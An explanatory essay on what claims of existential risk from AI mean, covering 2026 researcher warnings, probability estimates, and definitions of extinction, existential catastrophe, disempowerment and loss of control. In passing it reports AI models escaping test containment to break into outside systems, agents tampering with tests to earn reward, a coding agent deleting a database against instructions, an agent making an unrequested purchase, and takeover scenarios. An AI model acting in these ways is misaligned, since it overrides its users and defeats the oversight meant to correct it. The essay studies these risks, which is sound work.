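# What it means to say that advanced AI poses a risk to humanity as a whole

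## What people say when they warn that AI threatens humanity

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI drives humanity extinct or permanently destroys most of its potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, who wrote uneasily about intelligent machines between 1950 and 1966. People who voice it today have different disasters in mind. Some mean that everyone could die. Others mean that people could permanently lose control of their future, whether or not they survive, and others mean a very large disaster that leaves survivors who might rebuild.

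All of these versions were in circulation in September 2026, when the subject reached a mass audience. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI. Both companies, he wrote, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon expected systems that could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He also said that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting what his colleagues think, and he gave no probability. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit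 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure on them, but not fake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed that line less than an hour and a half after it appeared. Alignment science is research on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

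Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback, published a warning on September 9 as he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", after which "most people could die". Jason Wolfe, of OpenAI's technical staff, was less specific: "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction". But he saw many ways for AI to go badly and thought humanity would be lucky to avoid them all at the current pace.

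Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) gathered these posts under a headline about nine experts who warn that AI could kill everyone very soon. Only some of the nine had written that. Wolfe had declined to put odds on extinction. Anna Wang of Anthropic had written that no viable scientific plan yet exists for the risks of AI that improves itself, but she was describing the state of research and did not name an outcome. The strongest version spread furthest. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) observed that the views that reached the masses were among the most extreme, "moderate probabilities of mass extinction".

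The difference between "all humans" and "most people" matters because a tenth of humanity may recover if it survives and keeps its freedom. Humanity may never recover from a permanent loss of control, even if nobody dies.

### The one-sentence statement of 2023

The best-known warning that AI threatens humanity is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that hundreds of scientists and public figures signed in May 2023. According to the sentence, the world should treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, along with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

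The sentence gives no date, no probability and no explanation of how AI might kill everyone. Signatories could have had different dangers in mind, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed virus or a machine that nobody can switch off. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also leaves the scale of the feared harm unclear, since many people who fear a pandemic or a nuclear war expect survivors. The organisers wanted to make it easier to speak up about the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously. Leaving out the details helped, because people who disagree about mechanisms and dates can still sign the same 22 words.

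The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) specified that the danger comes from "advanced, future AI systems". The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment (people losing the ability to shape their own future) as immediate risks, distinct from a threat to human existence. Other writers, however, count disempowerment among the ultimate disasters. A week after the press release, the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* described extinction as one of several risks, alongside bias, cyberattacks and weaponization.

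### Models, agents and training

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from an enormous set of numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An automatic process called training adjusts those numbers. In pretraining, the stage Coxon worked on, a language model learns to predict vast amounts of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

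An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Developers choose the training tasks and how to score them, but they cannot write the goal directly into the model's parameters. A programming agent rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Tampering with the tests would be an example of misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intend.

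As of December 2026, leading models work for long stretches as agents, write software and produce new mathematics. An OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that in November Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. Agents have also done damage. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that this breach helped prompt Coxon to speak out.

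No company has built a superintelligence, however, and the September warnings were mostly about future systems. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). Coxon similarly told CNN that the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent is what scares him.

### What outcome, by what cause, and how likely by when

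To compare two warnings, a reader needs to know what outcome each speaker fears, what would cause it, how likely the speaker thinks it is, and by what date.

Hubinger's post is clear about the outcome, which is the death of every human being. It is fairly clear about the likelihood, which it puts at more than 10% by about 2036, though 11% and 60% would both fit. It is less explicit about the cause. Hubinger went straight on to say that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so he presumably had misaligned future systems in mind, but read literally, his figure could also cover deaths caused by people who use AI to build a weapon. Press reports then obscured the clearer parts. Maxwell's headline changed "more than 10%" to 10%, and the article's opening made the figure depend on a lack of proper safeguards, a condition Hubinger had not attached.

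Christiano expects AI to take over the work of AI research, perhaps within months, perhaps only after several years. Each improvement in AI would then yield more and better automated researchers, which would find the next improvement. This loop might stall as discoveries get harder or computing power runs short, and Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain. If it does not stall, he thinks the result would be superintelligence, and that six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago.

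The other half of Christiano's argument is misalignment. Developers currently use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can. An agent that pursues reward, or something that went along with reward in training, can gain by seeking power, undermining human control and covering its tracks. He thinks recent incidents show that this is more than theoretical. A very fast advance to superintelligence would make the flaw harder to fix and far more harmful if left unfixed.

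In a footnote, Christiano put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said only that deaths "could" follow, so 15% is an upper limit on the chance that most people die this way by 2029, not his estimate of that chance. He did not say how much lower it is. We also can't tell from these figures whether he or Hubinger is more worried, since Christiano gave odds of losing control within three years and Hubinger gave odds of extinction within ten.

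Christiano gave more numbers in November, first in a lecture in Toronto and then on a podcast. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quoted two from the lecture, and Constantin reported the one from the podcast. The numbers look inconsistent unless each is read with its outcome and condition.

| Occasion | Outcome | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
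| Written statement, September 9 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | None | 4% |
| Written statement, September 9 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | None | 15% |
| Lecture, November 10 | AI takeover | Not given | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | About 50% |
| Lecture, November 10 | Normal life ends through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | None | Maybe 20% |
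| Podcast, November 16 | AI takeover | One year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize decisive power against people's will. The 20% and the 10% date from the same week and do not conflict, because a takeover is only one way AI could end someone's normal life, and "collateral damage" covers much more. The rise from 4% in September to about 10% in November is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from the change of wording, but Constantin lists the recent mathematics among the reasons Christiano's view shifted, so Christiano had probably also become more worried. On the podcast he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. Assuming a takeover requires superintelligence, the two podcast figures together imply roughly a three-in-ten chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives.

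Warnings can easily lose their conditions when people repeat them. Christiano had tied the coin toss to the fastest and most careless way of building AI, but Wilkins opened by suggesting that a coin toss may be the best odds available over the next year or so. The lecture's most quoted line, reported in Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, was that most of the audience were more likely to die of an "AI accident" than of any other single cause. That line ranks causes of death and gives no date, and the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below 50%.

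Outcomes go missing too. AI researchers often trade estimates of "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI leads to disaster. Some who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains. In its report on the September alarm, Axios listed Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction next to a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things go "really, really badly". Amodei may be more worried about extinction than Hinton, or less. The two percentages cannot settle it. (How far anyone should trust such estimates is a separate matter, which comes up with the expert surveys.)

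### Four meanings of "risk"

Even when a warning specifies the outcome, cause and date, two people can misunderstand each other because they use "risk" differently. Kasirzadeh, who also signed the 2023 statement, distinguishes four uses of the word.

A risk can be an unwanted event that may happen, as when someone says that power-seeking AI systems pose an existential risk to humanity. (The example is Kasirzadeh's, and a slightly awkward one, since power-seeking sounds more like a cause.) A risk can also be the cause of such an event: insufficient testing of a model is a risk in this sense. Or it can be a probability, as in a 5% risk that a language model answers a question incorrectly. Finally, a risk can be an expected loss, which is the probability of the event multiplied by the damage it would do. Kasirzadeh's example is a language model that gives wrong medical advice 1% of the time,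 at an average liability cost of $500,000:

expected loss = 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000 per consultation

The 2023 signatories wrote of extinction as an event and did not have to estimate its probability to sign. Hubinger gave a probability. Coxon complained about a cause of the risk, companies racing each other, and someone could share that complaint while thinking extinction very unlikely.

People who give a low probability of extinction may still sound alarmed because the expected loss is so large. About eight billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 800 million lives, and a 1% chance to 80 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. Two researchers who agree on 1% can still disagree about whether that is small. Axios noted a similar split between AI companies and the public. People in a lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty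 about a new technology, but almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Expected loss is also harder to calculate for a permanent loss of control that kills nobody, because there is no obvious figure to multiply by the probability, whereas extinction at least provides a number of deaths to start from.

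## Which outcomes count as a disaster for humanity as a whole

Extinction is the narrowest of the disasters that people fear from AI, and it seems the easiest to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. By this definition, humans who could no longer have children would not yet be extinct, though without a remedy they would be within about a century. Existential catastrophe, global catastrophe, disempowerment and loss of control are broader and harder to define, and writers often use the same term to mean different things.

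### Why "extinction of the human species" is not enough

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, so the term's meaning depends on what counts as such a catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) starts with the obvious candidate, human extinction, and finds two faults with it.

One is that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. If people lasted until then, they would have suffered no catastrophe that anybody could have done anything about. She adds the word "premature" because the concern is dying out early.

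The word "species" causes more problems, because our descendants might evolve until biologists no longer classed them as *Homo sapiens*. The species would then have vanished, possibly without anyone having lost anything. Greaves extends the point to successors that people build, including AI. She argues that, judged impartially and without favoring humans for being human, a takeover by such beings need not be a catastrophe if they have the qualities that make humans special. She names two: an unusually high capacity for well-being, and the intelligence that let people raise their numbers and living standards and might one day take them to other planets.

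"Intelligent and sentient life on Earth" would be an improvement (sentient beings are those that can feel), but the definition shouldn't be limited to Earth. If Earth became uninhabitable while people lived well on other planets, that would wrongly count as a catastrophe. Dropping the location doesn't work either, because then the end of all life from Earth wouldn't count as a catastrophe if an unrelated alien civilization survived. Greaves settles on the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

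In a footnote, she says that an AI that felt nothing could replace humanity without causing an existential catastrophe, provided it created large numbers of other beings with good lives. Many readers will not want to take the impartial standpoint that far. Anyone who cares about the survival of humans as such will want to keep the word "human" in the definition, and it also belongs in any reading of Evan Hubinger's warning about "all humans". "Human extinction" is therefore best reserved for the death of every human being, leaving no descendants. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe is a separate question, though most people would find it easy to answer.

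### Existential catastrophe and the dictatorship that may not last

Even the repaired definition leaves out futures that seem about as bad as extinction. Greaves lists a war or pandemic that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence, a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to rule the world forever, and climate change so extreme that Earth can never again support many people.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he reworded the second half as "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential risk more briefly, as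 a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord doesn't list extinction separately because it would also destroy that potential.

Greaves uses one case to test several answers to the questions of what potential is and how to tell whether most of it has been lost. In this case, a totalitarian regime takes over the world. Its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. The question is whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe.

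Suppose we measure the loss by actual value, meaning how well the future turns out. The takeover was then an existential catastrophe if the regime lasts, but not if rebels soon topple it, and nobody living under the regime could know which. Greaves thinks this definition is reasonable, since people could still work beforehand to reduce the risk of such a takeover. Oddly, though, the definition can also make a simple act of kindness an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road changes who meets whom, and so which people are born, and one of those people might found a permanent world dictatorship a century later.

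Expected value avoids this by weighting each possible future by its probability. Some illustrative numbers, which are not from Greaves, show how it works. Score the future at 0 if humanity goes painlessly extinct today, at 100 if it stays free, at 5 if the regime lasts and at 100 if rebels overthrow it. Ignoring all other dangers, the expected value before the takeover is 100. Afterwards it is:

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95

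On Greaves's rule, an event is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

where E is expected value and α is some large fraction. She suggests that 90% would do, and so would 50%. The takeover destroys about 94% of what extinction would destroy, so it counts on either setting. It still counts if the rebels later win. In that case humanity has suffered an existential catastrophe and then enjoyed what Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt have named an existential eucatastrophe, an equally enormous stroke of good fortune.

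Bostrom and Ord instead define these disasters in terms of lost potential. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the 1% chance of escape keeps it at 100 and the takeover destroys none of it, which is surely wrong. Strictly speaking, nothing would ever count as a disaster on this reading, since Greaves points out that even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could restore humanity down to the last atom. Potential might also mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible from now on. But dictatorships are frightening because humanity probably won't act well, and this reading assumes that problem away. The remaining reading is expected value, so Greaves would rather use that term in the official definition and drop "potential".

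Greaves then has to say which probabilities count. In a variation on the case, AI has made revolt impossible, but only the regime's inner circle knows it, and everyone else still has hope. When the truth gets out years later, the public's hopes collapse, but it seems wrong to call the news the catastrophe, because the takeover had done the damage long before. Greaves handles this with counterfactual imaging, a tool from decision theory. Roughly, one asks how the future would go if the news came out while everything that led up to it stayed the same, rather than how good the future looks given the news. The news doesn't make the regime permanent, so it destroys no value. She also prefers to use the probabilities that the available evidence supports, regardless of how anyone feels about the future, though she admits that the argument for this isn't conclusive.

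Greaves finally adds the word "permanent", defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". Without that word, the definition would cover some temporary disasters. A powerful sadist, for example, might create so many tortured people this century that their suffering cancelled out the value of everyone due to live after 2200. Even if the sadist then died and life returned to normal, the loss of expected value could match that of extinction. Greaves excludes this case because the disasters people really worry about make the whole of the future worse.

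### Why the verdict depends on ethics

Greaves uses early extinction as the standard of comparison, which works only if early extinction is enormously bad. On a total view, the value of a world is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so early extinction is enormously bad because it prevents the lives of all the people who would have come later. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives if we count only people alive today. Including future people, as the total view does, makes the expected loss astronomically larger.

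A person-affecting view holds, roughly, that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist don't miss anything. On this view, killing eight billion people would still be terrible, but it is unclear how bad it would be that no one lived afterwards, and a slow, painless extinction might not be bad at all. Greaves expects that people with such views would still want a term for the very worst outcomes, and would probably apply it to a permanent totalitarian takeover.

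Other people give suffering much more weight than happiness, and they rank some futures below extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats "s-risks", possible futures with far more suffering than all of history has contained, as a special class of existential risk. Trillions of artificial minds might do computing work under terrible conditions, or researchers might simulate evolution without realising that the simulated creatures feel pain. On the scale above, extinction scores 0 and such a future might score −200, so a fall from 100 to −200 would lose three times as much as extinction. Someone who weighs suffering very heavily may doubt that even the ordinary human future deserves a positive score. A few writers share this doubt because of the harm people do to animals. People with this doubt cannot use early extinction as the standard for judging other disasters, and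 Greaves leaves open what should replace it.

Whether AI successors could be a good outcome also depends on one's ethics. A totalist who believed that the successors were sentient and happy could welcome them, especially if there were a great many. People who value humanity for its own sake would see the same outcome as the loss of what they wanted to protect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of "AI successionists" favour letting AI succeed humanity. Some explicitly oppose any human suffering or destruction along the way. Others are more extreme, such as those behind Way of the Future, an attempt to found a religion that reportedly centred on worshipping a godhead based on AI.

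### The proposal to reserve "existential" for extinction

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, use "existential risk" primarily to mean the risk of human extinction, which would avoid most of these difficulties. They acknowledge that philosophers also include permanent collapse and inescapable dystopias, but they find that discussions of AI are mostly about extinction. They also criticize both sides of the AI debate for using "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably.

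An advantage of the proposal is that whether everyone is dead is a question of fact, which can be answered without settling population ethics. Ord and Cotton-Barratt have also suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might be useful, for example in scientific discussions where value judgements are unwelcome.

But English already has the phrase "extinction risk", and using it when one means extinction is a simpler way to avoid loose talk than narrowing "existential risk". If both phrases meant extinction, there would be no term that also covers a permanent dictatorship. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for futures in which people go on existing, but she takes that as a reason to find a better word for the broad idea, which people would still need. The claim about usage also doesn't fit the warnings of autumn 2026 very well, since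 Paul Christiano's written figures were for loss of control, not extinction.

### Global catastrophe

A global catastrophe is very serious harm on a worldwide scale, but writers set very different thresholds for it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at either several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Grey and Segerie use the term for events that affect at least about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. A US statute gives no number and refers to events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

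Even with a numerical threshold, it matters whether one counts only deaths or everyone affected. Grey and Segerie give the 1918 influenza, with 50 to 100 million deaths, as a historical example. Those deaths were well under a tenth of the people then alive, so the pandemic meets their threshold only because "affected" covers more than the dead.

They also require that humanity can eventually recover, whereas *Dimensional Characterization* treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. Keeping the two categories separate is more useful, because otherwise "AI could cause a global catastrophe" might mean anything from a bad pandemic to human extinction. For Sienicki and Sienicki, recovery requires only that survivors can preserve or restore enough for a viable human future, even one with quite different institutions and technologies.

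### Disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as an existential outcome when people permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilization is going, along with any realistic way of getting that influence back. Death tolls don't measure this loss, because everyone might still be alive and prosperous.

People can hand important work to AI without being disempowered. For example, a country can let AI run its power grid and keep the authority, skills and alternatives it would need to remove the system. Disempowerment begins when people still have the formal right to remove the system but can no longer exercise that right.

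The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, distinguishes three forms. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want, whether or not they rule anyone. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. Any of these could happen suddenly or gradually.

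### Loss of control

Unlike extinction and disempowerment, which happen to people, loss of control in its usual sense is a change in the relation between people and AI systems, and harm to people is a further step. The most widely reviewed definition is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce. The report defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It concentrates on active loss of control, in which the systems themselves undermine oversight, rather than passive loss of control, which comes from people relying on AI too heavily. Experts disagree about how bad the results would be, including whether extinction is plausible.

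"Extremely costly or impossible" replaced the 2025 edition's phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that the older phrase left it unclear whether a difficult and expensive recovery would count. They compared it with the European Union's code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI, which covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording is too broad. Read literally, it applies to a coding agent that recently wiped a company's database against explicit instructions, and to OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

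To find out what researchers have in mind, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The team then proposed three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The deleted database and the unwanted purchase belong here, and Stix and colleagues would not call them loss of control at all.
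- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people can do it, perhaps at enormous cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here, including engineered pandemics, war and failures of critical infrastructure.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as anything can be. The remaining four scenarios are here, and all of them end in human extinction.

The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion of damage. This is the figure the US government set in 2011 for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. None of the 12 scenarios fell below it, which is decent evidence that researchers don't use "loss of control" for minor mistakes, such as an agent buying the wrong item.

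Dollar estimates are a poor measure of the worst outcomes, though. Valuing human extinction at $550 trillion works out to about $69,000 per person. The bounded category runs from $1.4 billion to just under $550 trillion, so it includes both a bad hurricane season and the ruin of most of the world. The team plotted severity against persistence, but for lack of data they used the same dollar estimate for both, so the graph has only one dimension. They also left out disempowerment as too uncertain. A comfortable life under AI rule might involve no financial loss and could even register as economic growth.

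Chin and colleagues object that the discussion asks what people must control without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving the goals must also depend on what one does, so a person who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. For humanity, control means being able to choose a future, notice when things are going wrong, and do something about it. They give the example of the ozone layer. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer is slowly recovering.

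Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if courts receive so much AI-generated fake evidence that they can no longer do their work. People might also stay in control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system. But the definition also covers everyday events such as missing a train or losing an election, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge, so "loss of control" means little until one adds who has lost control and at what level. For warnings about humanity as a whole, the narrower definition of Bengio and colleagues is more informative, but it leaves out some of the outcomes people most fear.

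### Six outcomes compared

The table below shows how the definitions differ by applying them to the same cases. It uses Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe with a total view of ethics, and uses "global catastrophe" only for disasters from which humanity may recover. It assumes that the rule by AI and the dictatorship are both permanent.

| Outcome | Human extinction | Existential catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Disempowerment |
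|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dead | Yes | Yes | No, worse | Yes |
| 90% dead, with later recovery | No | Only if recovery had looked very unlikely | Yes | Temporary at most |
| Comfortable people under AI rule | No | Depends on what people lose | No | Yes |
| Permanent dictatorship of a few people with AI | No | Yes | No, worse | Yes, for all but the rulers |
| 100,000 deaths from a cyberattack | No | No | No | No |
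| Gradual replacement by conscious successors | Yes, unless successors count as descendants | Not if their lives go well | No | Yes, for humans |

For Swoboda and colleagues the first column would also settle what is existential, and the dictatorship would drop out.

If 90% of people died, about 800 million would remain, roughly as many as lived in the middle of the eighteenth century. If they later recovered, the disaster would not have destroyed humanity's future. But if their chance of recovery had been 1% at the time, the disaster would still count as an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition, just as a dictatorship can even if rebels later overthrow it.

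The definitions differ most over a future in which people live comfortably under AI rule. Sienicki and Sienicki count this outcome as existential however prosperous people are. For a totalist who cares only about well-being, little may be lost if the AI rulers let humanity grow and flourish, but most of the possible future would be lost if a billion contented people were confined to one planet forever. Greaves allows that losing something other than well-being could also be bad enough to count, and self-government is a natural candidate. Another is the sense of purpose, which Grey and Segerie say people might lose once machines did everything better.

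Definitions of control sort the same outcomes differently:

| Outcome | AI outside anyone's control (Bengio and colleagues) | Degree (Stix and colleagues) | Can people set and reach goals? (Chin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dead | Depends on the cause | Strict, if uncontrolled AI caused it | Nobody is left to set any |
| 90% dead, with later recovery | Depends on the cause | Bounded, if uncontrolled AI caused it | Barely, until the recovery |
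| Comfortable people under AI rule | Yes, if people cannot take power back | Not covered | In daily life, but not for humanity's future |
| Permanent dictatorship of a few people with AI | No, the rulers control it | None | Only the rulers |
| 100,000 deaths from a cyberattack | Depends on the cause | Bounded, if uncontrolled AI caused it | Mostly |
| Gradual replacement by conscious successors | Yes, if they are AI systems that answer to nobody | Not covered | Less and less |

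"Depends on the cause" appears so often because a person could use an obedient AI system to kill on any of these scales. The dictatorship is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe without loss of control in the usual sense, since the AI does exactly what its owners want. A government that prepared only for AI escaping human control would be unprepared for this outcome.

The cyberattack shows the reverse. Killing 100,000 people would be an appalling crime or accident, but 100,000 people are only one in 80,000 of the world's population. If an AI system that nobody could easily stop had done it, the attack would still be far past the threshold for bounded loss of control. Even at $14,000 per death, the damage would come to $1.4 billion.

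Moral views differ most about the gradual replacement of humans by AI. Someone who values the human species itself would object that the species had died out. On a person-affecting view, the replacement may harm no one if everyone lives a full life and has no children. A totalist could call it one of the best things that ever happened, but only if the AI successors are conscious. If they feel nothing and create nobody who does, the replacement would be an existential catastrophe. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in AI systems, so the last generation of humans might not know which of these outcomes was happening.

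## How the claim differs from misuse, accident and security risks

"Misuse", "accident" and "security" refer to causes of harm, while "a risk to humanity as a whole" refers to how much harm there would be and how long it would last. A terrorist attack using AI might kill twelve people, or it could conceivably cause extinction. Worrying about terrorists with AI is therefore compatible with worrying about extinction, though people sometimes talk as if one had to choose.

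Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. In an accident, an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. A security risk involves an adversary who attacks, steals or subverts an AI system, or who attacks others with its help. Structural risk arises from incentives, competition and institutions, with no single culprit. In principle, any of these causes could lead to harm on any scale:

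| Cause | A few victims | Hundreds or thousands of deaths | Global catastrophe | Humanity as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A fraudster fakes a relative's voice to get money | A group makes a nerve agent with a model's help | A group releases an engineered virus that kills a tenth of humanity | A small clique uses obedient AI to rule the world permanently |
| Accident | A self-driving car's vision system misses a pedestrian | A faulty AI controller blacks out a region in midwinter | A warning system mistakes a satellite launch for an attack and sets off a nuclear war | A misaligned superintelligence takes over and kills everyone |
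| Security | A thief takes customer records from a chatbot company | Hackers hijack the AI that runs a chemical plant | Saboteurs corrupt a military AI and so start a war between great powers | Spies steal a superintelligence, run it without safeguards and lose control of it |
| Structure | Engineers disable a car's emergency brake to keep up with competitors | Rival drug makers rush AI-designed medicines through testing | AI makes hidden missile submarines easy to find, and a country strikes first in a crisis | Firms and armies hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up, until people cannot take them back |

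Most of these examples are invented, and some are far more likely than others. An entry in the last column means only that the combination is consistent with the meanings of the terms.

The cause of a disaster gives some clue to its scale. A fraudster depends on other people having money, and hardly anyone wants to kill everyone, including themselves. Misuse would therefore probably cause extinction only if a weapon did more damage than its makers planned. A misaligned superintelligence might have no reason to leave anyone alive. But these are differences in likelihood that need supporting arguments, and classifying a risk as misuse doesn't settle whether anyone would survive it.

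### How researchers sort the causes

By 2019 most analysts divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that analyses of both kinds tend to stop at the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved unexpectedly. They gave the example of the European railways of 1914, which nobody misused and which ran as designed. On one account, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a crisis into a world war.

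Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added structure as a third perspective. Applying it means asking whether the danger would go away if one person behaved better. A more careful engineer can prevent some accidents, and the police can stop a particular criminal. But in many situations, someone else would soon do much the same thing. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than which skier set it off.

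AI can make nuclear war more likely even if no AI system fires a weapon. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If better data processing let one country track another's missile submarines, both would have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

Existing pressures also affect how people build AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

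Later writers sorted the causes differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists two schemes from 2023: Dan Hendrycks and co-authors named four sources of catastrophic risk, while Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell named six types according to who is accountable. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues used three categories in the *International AI Safety Report*. The schemes correspond roughly as follows:

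| Scheme | Someone intends harm | The system does what nobody intended | Someone knows of the harm and goes ahead | Incentives, with no single culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | No separate category | Structure |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Malicious use | Organizational risks; rogue AIs | No separate category | AI race |
| Critch and Russell | Criminal weaponization; state weaponization | Impact "bigger than expected" or "worse than expected" | Willful indifference | Diffusion of responsibility |
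| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunctions | No separate category | Systemic risks |

Each of these categories can include harms of very different severity. Bengio and colleagues count both a chatbot making up a fact and loss of control over AI as malfunctions. Their systemic risks, which result from the widespread use of AI, include both a shortage of entry-level jobs and people becoming less able to make their own choices.

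"Accident" also covers two different kinds of failure. *Dimensional Characterization* separates harm caused by incompetence, where a model fails at something people want, from harm caused by competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian is an example of the first kind. The accident that people fear for humanity as a whole is usually of the second kind, involving an extremely competent system with the wrong goal. Making AI more reliable at its tasks would help prevent the first kind but might do nothing to prevent the second.

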